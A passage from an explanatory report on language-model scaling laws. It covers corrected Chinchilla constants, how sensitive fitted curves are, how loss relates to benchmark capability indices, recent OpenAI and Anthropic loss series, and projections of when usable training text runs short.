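The two studies agree on the counting error and on the minor role of decay. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the rest, because their experiments used about 1,000 times as much compute and exposed the warmup problem, which Pearce and Song did not identify. However, they tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour the ratio they found. They reply that tuning matters most for the smallest models, where the old settings had favoured much higher ratios, and their re-analysis of the tuning runs suggests that this choice had only a small effect.

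Each of these mistakes distorted the results for small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line. An error of the same percentage at every scale would only have moved the line up or down. When the slope is wrong, the prediction error grows the further the line is extended. Chinchilla's compute budget was about 23,000 times the largest in the grid used by Porian and colleagues. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted model size by a factor of 2.7.

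### The corrected Chinchilla constants

The Chinchilla study's third method gave a noticeably different answer from the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI investigated why. They read the losses from the colours of points in a published chart, to an accuracy of about 0.01. They then left out five runs that trained a model on very little text for its size, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

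| | Published, rounded | Published, full precision | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Best tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOPs | 153 | 93 | 16 |

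The last two rows follow from the formula for the best split. At Chinchilla's budget, the refit gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind trained. The old constants give a smaller model and far more text, which is inconsistent with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that the same study made famous.

Two mistakes account for the difference. The smaller was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent on the number of tokens, this raises the data term by 13% at 10¹¹ tokens. The larger was that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best constants, as Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed.

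The early stop also explains DeepMind's implausibly narrow confidence intervals. DeepMind reported that the growth exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. To estimate such an interval, researchers refit the formula to thousands of random samples of their runs, allowing repeats within each sample, and use the spread of the estimates to measure the uncertainty. If the fitting program stops almost as soon as it starts, every sample gives nearly the same estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues put the 80% interval at about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would have required about 600,000 runs, and DeepMind had a little over 400.

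A later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), supports them. It recovered 115 points from a Chinchilla chart and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide around a central estimate of 0.50. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every resample from one finished fit, a common shortcut.

With the corrected constants, more text still lowers the loss, but a shortage of text raises it less than the published formula implies. Under the refit, ten times the tokens removes 57% of the data term, compared with 48% under the rounded constants, but the term is smaller to begin with. In the earlier example of a developer with 86.3 billion tokens where 863 billion would be ideal, the shortage adds 0.12 to the data term instead of 0.17.

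Even the corrected constants are uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, B rose from 2,085 to 12,530 and β from 0.37 to 0.45, while the growth exponent for model size stayed at 0.51. The data therefore constrain how parameters and tokens should grow together much more tightly than they constrain any single constant in the data term. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

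*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that different ways of calculating the sizes of the models in the original Chinchilla study disagree by up to 15.2%, but that the choice between them hardly changes the fitted constants or the best ratio of training tokens to parameters.

### Small choices and long extrapolations

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a toy simulation of a scaling study. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), readers can change how precisely the simulation records losses, how noisy the losses are and which range of runs goes into the fit, and see that small changes produce very different forecasts.

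A hand calculation shows the same effect. Suppose a researcher measures losses of 3.00, 2.65 and 2.40 at three budgets, each ten times the previous one, and fits L = E + aC^(−b). The three points determine E, a and b exactly. In the table, only the last measurement varies, by 0.01 in each direction.

| Last measured loss | Floor, E | Exponent, b | Forecast at 10,000 times the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
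| 2.39 | 1.64 | 0.129 | 1.87 |
| 2.40 | 1.78 | 0.146 | 1.94 |
| 2.41 | 1.89 | 0.164 | 2.00 |

The curves are almost indistinguishable over the measured range. On the middle curve, though, lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.87 would take several hundred times as much compute. The curve with the steepest exponent gives the worst forecast because it also has a higher floor, so comparing exponents without their floors can be quite misleading. Real studies have more points, which average out some of the noise, but not always many more. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which studies how running costs change the best model size, bases its fit on only 47 experiments.

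A close fit is weak evidence that a scaling law will forecast accurately. On the Farseer runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, and Videau and colleagues measured an average error of 0.8% within the fitted range and 2.5% on the runs farthest from it. When they fitted the same formula to only an L-shaped part of the grid of runs, the error on those distant runs rose to 9.8%, so the choice of which models to train affected the forecast. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this kind of problem the Rashomon effect, a term from statistics for when several different models explain the same data about equally well.

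Readers often can't check these choices. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 scaling papers, 45 of which fitted power laws, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. When they varied such details in their own analysis, some of the conclusions changed. They propose a checklist covering the hypothesis, training set-up, data collection and fitting method.

### Comparing losses across tokenizers and test sets

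Even a sound fit can mislead someone who compares its losses with another group's, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. DeepMind's tokenizer had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while Kaplan's had 50,257.

The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

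The page in the earlier example had a loss of 2.4 per token over 250 tokens, or 3.0 per token over 200. If the page is 1,000 bytes long, both results come to 0.87 bits per byte. For a fixed tokenizer and test text, converting to bits per byte multiplies the whole loss curve by a constant, so it changes E, A and B but not the exponents.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. The Chinchilla rule of twenty tokens per parameter means 80 bytes of text per parameter with the first tokenizer and 100 with the second, so the rule depends partly on the tokenizer DeepMind used.

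Loss per byte is still hard to compare across languages. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and most Chinese characters three, so the same information can occupy different numbers of bytes. Comparisons across test sets are also unreliable, because a model trained mostly on code, for instance, will have an advantage on a test made of code. Models also predict better when they are given more of the preceding text, so a fair comparison gives each model the same amount.

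When the test sets have to differ, the rate of improvement is more informative than the raw loss. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) fits a power law to the ratio of a model's errors on two test sets as compute, C, grows. If the error falls as C^(−0.07) on one set and C^(−0.05) on the other, the ratio falls as C^(−0.02), and a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by 13%. A flat ratio means extra compute reduces both errors at the same rate, even if one set remains much harder to predict.

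## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

A lower loss usually means a more capable model if the models belong to one family and went through the same kind of post-training. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it does the tasks people use it for. Raschka makes this distinction when discussing OpenAI's latest figures, and adds that loss still correlates remarkably well with how good models seem in use. The strength of that correlation matters to the case for data efficiency because researchers mostly measure the value of extra text by how much it reduces loss.

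### From compute to loss to score

Before paying for a large training run, developers want to know what the finished model will be able to do. They usually predict this in two steps. A scaling law gives the loss expected from the planned compute, and a second curve, fitted to existing models, converts that loss into a predicted benchmark score.

Training compute can predict a model's loss very accurately. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the losses of smaller models to the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that these models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code.

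For the step from loss to score, Gadre and colleagues used 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three different mixtures of text. They related a model's error rate on benchmark questions to its loss L:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

When the loss is very high, the last term approaches zero and the error approaches ε, roughly the error rate from guessing. Because perplexity is e^L, the formula is a power law in perplexity. The same reduction in loss lowers the error more for a stronger model. For example, with invented constants of ε = 0.75, k = 2.5 and γ = 0.8, cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 lowers the error from 52% to 41%, and cutting it again to 2.0 lowers the error to 25%.

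Gadre and colleagues successfully used this curve to forecast much larger runs' average error over 17 tasks. But averaging hides a lot of variation between tasks, and they had picked tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance. Mistakes also accumulate in a two-step forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can reveal about large ones, notes that laws for benchmark scores have the same tuning problems as laws for loss, and that these problems compound across several training stages and many evaluations.

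### Smooth losses and sudden jumps

A benchmark score can stay near zero through several increases in scale and then climb quickly, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout. Suppose each answer on a test is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the average loss on the answer tokens is L, the model's chance of producing the whole answer is e^(−10L). In the table, the loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute. (Real losses on text fall much more slowly.)

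| Relative compute | Loss per answer token | Typical probability of each right token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The values in the loss column form a straight line on a log-log plot. But on a test with 50 such questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next smallest would get about one answer right. Someone who had tested only those two would see little sign that a larger model would score 61%.

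Wei and colleagues (2022) drew attention to curves of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. On arithmetic problems, for instance, a score that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers rose smoothly where the all-or-nothing score had jumped.

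The reply explains many cases, but *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from later studies that a careful choice of metric removes only some of the irregularity. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model answers correctly only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. Suppose its probability for the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.15 while its probability for one wrong option rises from 0.12 to 0.18. The loss on the right answer falls, but the model still answers incorrectly.

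Loss is also an average over all the tokens in the test text, so a large change in a rare skill may barely affect it. If one token in a thousand depends on some skill and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.004.

### How many benchmark scores are predictable?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results task by task in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) closely fit a scaling law that is linear after the score is transformed. Other work has found tasks on which larger models do worse, and some on which scores fall with scale before rising again.

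Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. This is a more serious problem for forecasters than the low figure of 39%, because a task that scales well in one laboratory's set-up may not do so in another's. The figure also depends on what counts as a good fit. A score that follows an S-shaped curve does not fit a straight line, but a forecaster who knew the shape might still predict it.

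In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered benchmark results for about 100 public models rather than training their own. A few underlying capability factors accounted for most of the differences in scores, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those capabilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves that the researchers could predict from weaker models. The researchers could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks over many steps, from its results on simpler tests.

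Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) applies a similar idea without using loss. It uses a model's release date to predict its Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and then uses the rating to predict scores on agent benchmarks. It makes separate forecasts for models with basic prompts and tools and for models with carefully optimised ones, since the same model can score very differently with each.

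Loss predicts test scores best when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have matching capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer. This fits the mixed record on individual tasks, because a different mixture of text can teach a model more or less of what a particular test measures.

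Some methods of improving data efficiency change the training text, which makes loss a less reliable guide to capability. A better architecture or stronger regularisation leaves the text unchanged, so a lower loss should translate into better benchmark scores fairly reliably. When researchers filter the text or have another model rewrite it, they need to check benchmark scores as well.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

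To compare loss with capability over several years, researchers need a measure of capability that stays useful for that long. Most benchmarks don't stay useful, because the best models approach a perfect score within months or years, so two models released years apart may have no useful test in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical framework that puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is a form of item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

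expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the measured ones as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

For example, suppose one model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. If both slopes are 1, its capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. A newer model scores 50% on the hard benchmark and has not been tested on the easy one. Its capability therefore equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, which is two units above the older model's capability, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy benchmark. The index can rank models from incomplete results in this way, as notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain.

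Ho and colleagues make no assumption about how capability changes with time or compute, so the index is a reasonable check on trends in loss. But its scale comes from the formula, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same real improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Developers also train models with popular benchmarks in mind, which can raise the index faster than general ability. The estimates also have margins of error. For example, Epoch AI's figure for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

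Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, based on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few results link the internal benchmarks to the external ones.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI published 13 losses on its own code, which allow a direct comparison with the index. The loss is 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) adds a figure of about 0.76 for an unnamed later model. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 47%, up from 40% for GPT-4.

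Cotra and Denain, at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from about a dozen points and the researchers also had to estimate where the lines meet. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit.

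The ratio is high partly because the earlier line is so flat. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, and that steady improvement begins with GPT-5.3. On this reading, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

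gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI simply caught up on delayed work. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research arriving at once. Fixing the pretraining problems would have let the company apply all those improvements, and its unused computing capacity, within a few months. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to beat.

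The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting the losses for it. That change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026. But if the new tokens are longer, the change would have raised the loss per token from GPT-4o onward, making progress before the break look slower than it was and exaggerating the contrast with progress afterward.

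Ord has also pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which should help them on a test made of code. Ivanov tested part of this objection on open-weight models in a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material correlated strongly, and the choice between them barely changed his results. This gives some support for using code to measure general pretraining quality. It does not rule out that OpenAI changed its training mixture in early 2026, which outsiders can't check without the company's losses on other kinds of text.

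A second company's figures help to separate these explanations. On 4 December, Anthropic published its own series, starting with Claude 1 in 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the series ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2. Each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

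Techkoll reports that METR interprets the new series as showing that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less distinctly, and had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account of a delay specific to OpenAI. But such a delay can't explain why Anthropic also sped up, so some of the acceleration probably has a cause common to both companies.

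### Similar loss, different capability

Pachocki published the series as part of a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's Kaplan objected that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The table lists that pair with his other examples, using figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the index.

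| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. The 3-point gap between the first two Claude models is small enough to be partly noise, if the margins of error resemble those of the public index, but the other gaps are less likely to be noise.

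GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also in the table, are both conventional chat models without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it suggests that loss is still a useful guide to capability when models have similar post-training.

Loss and capability have also moved separately over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time. In early 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change in trend.

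On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long chains of reasoning. A model that gets better at this can raise its benchmark scores while its loss hardly changes. The two capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect this progress. Over the years, OpenAI's models have differed in how much of their improvement came from lower loss and how much from better use of output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its reports.

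An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, gives the hypothesis some support. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. If much of the gain since 2024 came from using more tokens and tools, it should be smallest on a test that restricts both. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained settings, which would also make the gain smaller there.

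The trends at individual companies also point to post-training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) separates the ECI by developer and finds that the rate of improvement doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speedup is the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. Others have attributed it to AI agents speeding up research. The data on each company is sparse, and both causes could have contributed.

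### How fast does capability rise at a fixed loss?

Comparisons between pairs of models show that the relation between loss and capability can shift, but not how fast it usually does. Ivanov estimated the rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He included every reasoning model that had a known ECI score and an available base model (the version before post-training), except one that was too large for his machine.

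He measured each base model's loss on text written after every model's training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a simple formula:

ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient b measures how capability changes with loss, and c measures the yearly gain in capability when loss stays the same. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores (R² = 0.90), and c was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c was 52% of that rise (interval 35% to 75%).

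On this estimate, about half of the progress in these models would have happened even if pretraining loss had stayed the same. The same 6.9 points a year would be 42% of Epoch AI's trend for the best models of any kind, which is 16.6 points a year. Neither percentage includes the initial jump from ordinary chat models to reasoning models, because every model in the sample was already a reasoning model.

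The split is less certain than the high R² might suggest. Newer models tend to have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the effect of loss from the effect of time with only 19 models, and the interval is wide. The release date also captures everything besides loss that improved, including post-training, longer reasoning and perhaps training aimed at benchmarks. Results for single companies differed more from the overall figure, although 52% stayed within their margins of error.

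Ivanov concludes that if the result carries over to the leading closed models, Pachocki's proposed cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. He is unsure that it would carry over, especially if developers responded to the cap by shifting their effort to post-training. Kaplan also raises the possibility of this shift and considers it a risk in itself, because reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems.

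### What a loss forecast can support

A developer who keeps the same data and post-training can use a predicted loss to roughly estimate the next model's capability. Over several years, the conversion from loss to capability goes out of date. At the rate Ivanov measured, a curve fitted in January 2025 would underestimate the ECI of a model released 18 months later by about 10 points, even if the loss forecast were perfect.

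A forecast of general strength is also little help in predicting particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). The results of Lourie and colleagues support his point, since most of their individual tasks did not follow the simple trend.

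Loss is even less trustworthy when developers have a reason to manipulate it. oaoage lists this among Kaplan's objections, since choices about the training mixture and test format can change the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary English but could still be extremely capable.

Researchers who study data efficiency have less reason to worry about manipulation because they can train two models on the same source of text, test both on the same held-out sample and give both the same post-training. If one method then reaches a lower loss from the same unique tokens, it should usually score higher on benchmarks too. The size of that gain depends on the post-training, so a fivefold data-efficiency multiplier does not mean the model is five times as capable.

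## Will training text run short while compute keeps growing?

The case for data-efficiency research rests on six premises, and some have much better evidence than others.

1. Developers will keep multiplying the compute they use to train the largest language models. Records up to 2026 support this, although for closed models they rely on outside estimates.
2. People publish new text far more slowly than compute grows. The evidence is indirect, because nobody measures the growth of the web's text directly.
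3. Developers will use most of the usable text within a few years. This depends on how much text exists, and the estimates span a factor of ten.
4. Once new text runs out, larger models trained on the same text approach a limit. The Chinchilla formula implies such a limit.
5. The limit is high enough to hold back what models can do. How high it is depends heavily on the constants and shape of the fitted formula.
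6. Researchers can find methods that learn more from each token, at a lower cost than finding or generating more text. The fivefold multiplier that Kim and colleagues estimated is encouraging, but it comes from only 200 million tokens.

If all six hold, research on data efficiency will become more valuable relative to research on compute efficiency. The first two are not enough on their own, because a dataset can grow quickly for years and still be a small part of all existing text.

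### Growth of compute, datasets and text

Epoch AI analysed models released between 2010 and May 2024 and found that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models in general (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6) and about fivefold a year for the largest language models after mid-2020. It recommends summarising the trend as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still reports fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020.

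The growth in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is consistent with this trend. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs in May 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 10²⁵ by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, falls between the two, but it is Epoch's own estimate, so the comparison is more a consistency check than an independent test.

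Training datasets double in size about every eight months, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). That is about 2.8-fold growth a year. Epoch AI gives a higher figure for language-model datasets, 3.7-fold a year.

The growth of text is harder to establish. Kim and colleagues use 3% a year, citing *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) among other sources. Villalobos and colleagues had to work from proxies. The amount of text on an average web page has risen by 2% to 4% a year since 2013, and the number of internet users is rising at about the same rate, but the number of pages in Google's index seems to have stayed roughly constant for a decade. They settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year for the growth of the web's text.

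| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.1× | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Language-model datasets | 3.7× | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Language-model datasets | 2.8× | 8 months | Stanford, via Space War |
| Language-model datasets, 2010–2024 | 2.4× | 10 months | Villalobos and colleagues |
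| Web text | 1.03× | 23 years | Kim and colleagues |
| Web text, top of the range | 1.10× | 7 years | Villalobos and colleagues |

The uncertainty about web text matters little here. If the web grew by 20% a year for ten years, it would end up 2.4 times as large as if it grew by 10% a year. Datasets have historically grown by about that much in a single year.

Datasets could grow this fast because they started out tiny compared with the web. GPT-3's dataset had about 370 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the indexed web. Developers can enlarge a dataset by crawling more pages, loosening their filters or adding languages, and much of the text they add is years old. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that its developers got 28% more unique code tokens by taking fresh copies of the major code-hosting sites and collecting more web pages containing code.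 They also trained a classifier to find useful facts in web pages of middling or low quality.

Datasets cannot keep growing this quickly. A dataset of 33 trillion tokens that doubled every eight months would reach 300 trillion in just over two years, while the web's text would grow by about 6%. After that, developers could get more human text only as fast as people wrote it.

### How much usable text exists

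Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of public text on the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, then adjusted the total for quality and repetition.

| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw tokens on the indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
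| Share good enough for training | | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeating the text | | 3 to 5 times |

Multiplying the central values in the first three rows gives about 440 trillion raw tokens. The published figure of 510 trillion is the median of a simulation that draws each quantity from its range. The page count is the least certain quantity, since its upper bound is twelve times its lower bound.

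The quality adjustment comes from filtering experiments. In one, models did best when researchers kept only about a tenth of a raw web crawl. The repetition adjustment is based on findings that a model learns more from several passes over a text than from one. Those findings allowed for a gain of up to 15 times, but Villalobos and colleagues capped it at 5 because reaching the higher figure would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient.

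Multiplying 510 trillion by the geometric midpoints of the last two ranges, 0.2 and 3.9, gives about 400 trillion tokens, which matches the charts in the paper. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. These are effective tokens, which count repeated text as the amount of new text it is estimated to be worth. Without the gain from repetition, the central estimate falls to about 100 trillion tokens of unique, usable text.

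To estimate when this stock will run out, they combined two projections of dataset size. One continues the historical growth of 2.4 times a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, which gives D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of tokens and C is compute in FLOPs. The median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter, the median year becomes 2027.

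The forecast has already changed once. The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on an estimated supply of about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could beat curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repetition worked better than expected, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Both increases came from finding more use for existing text, which is a reason to expect further revisions, perhaps in the same direction.

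### Checking the forecast against recent models

Epoch AI lists 30 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025. If the largest datasets had kept doubling every eight months, they would have reached about 120 trillion tokens by mid-2026. Even the slower growth that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, from their lower starting point, gives 58 trillion for 2026.

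Published datasets have fallen short of both. DeepSeek pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the 15 trillion it used for V3 in December 2024, but still slightly less than Qwen3's total. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, itself the product of 15.5 trillion tokens, on another 15 trillion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The second batch included multimodal files as well as text. (Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without explanation. Its entry for the smaller model released on the same day is 23 trillion, so the larger figure deserves little weight.)

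Token counts are only roughly comparable between models. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any other tokenizer in the paper's comparison. Counts can also include machine-written text, such as the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens used to pretrain *K2-Horizon* (2026).

On these figures, open-weight developers were not about to exhaust the stock in 2026, the earliest year in the forecast. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 11% of the effective stock of 300 trillion, but about a third of the central estimate for unique, usable text. That share ranges from 16% to 65% depending on how strict the filtering is. The second comparison is better for judging how much new text is left to find.

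The reason published datasets stopped growing is unclear. Good text may be getting scarce, or developers may have found that better text improves models more than additional text does. DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated and templated web pages and made a particular effort to find long documents such as scientific papers, which fits either explanation. The leading closed developers don't publish their dataset sizes and may be using larger datasets.

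### What an unlimited model could learn from the text

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of text would cost. In L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the size term disappears as N goes to infinity, leaving

L = E + B/D^β.

This is the lowest loss a model of any size could reach on D tokens, if the formula holds at that scale. For 33 trillion tokens and the corrected constants from Epoch AI's refit, D^β is (3.3 × 10¹³)^0.3658, or about 88,000. The data term is then 2,085/88,000 = 0.024, and the loss is 1.817 + 0.024 = 1.841. The table also shows results for the whole effective stock and for the original constants.

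| Constants | Data term at 33 trillion | Data term at 300 trillion | Loss at 33 trillion | Loss at 300 trillion | Gain from the extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.067 | 0.036 | 1.757 | 1.726 | 0.031 |
| Published, full precision | 0.058 | 0.031 | 1.751 | 1.724 | 0.027 |
| Corrected | 0.024 | 0.011 | 1.841 | 1.828 | 0.013 |

With the rounded constants, using all the text instead of a ninth of it lowers the loss by 0.031, which raises the typical probability of the right token by about 3%. With the corrected constants, the gain is less than half as large. In the corrected fit, more of the remaining loss is E, the irreducible part.

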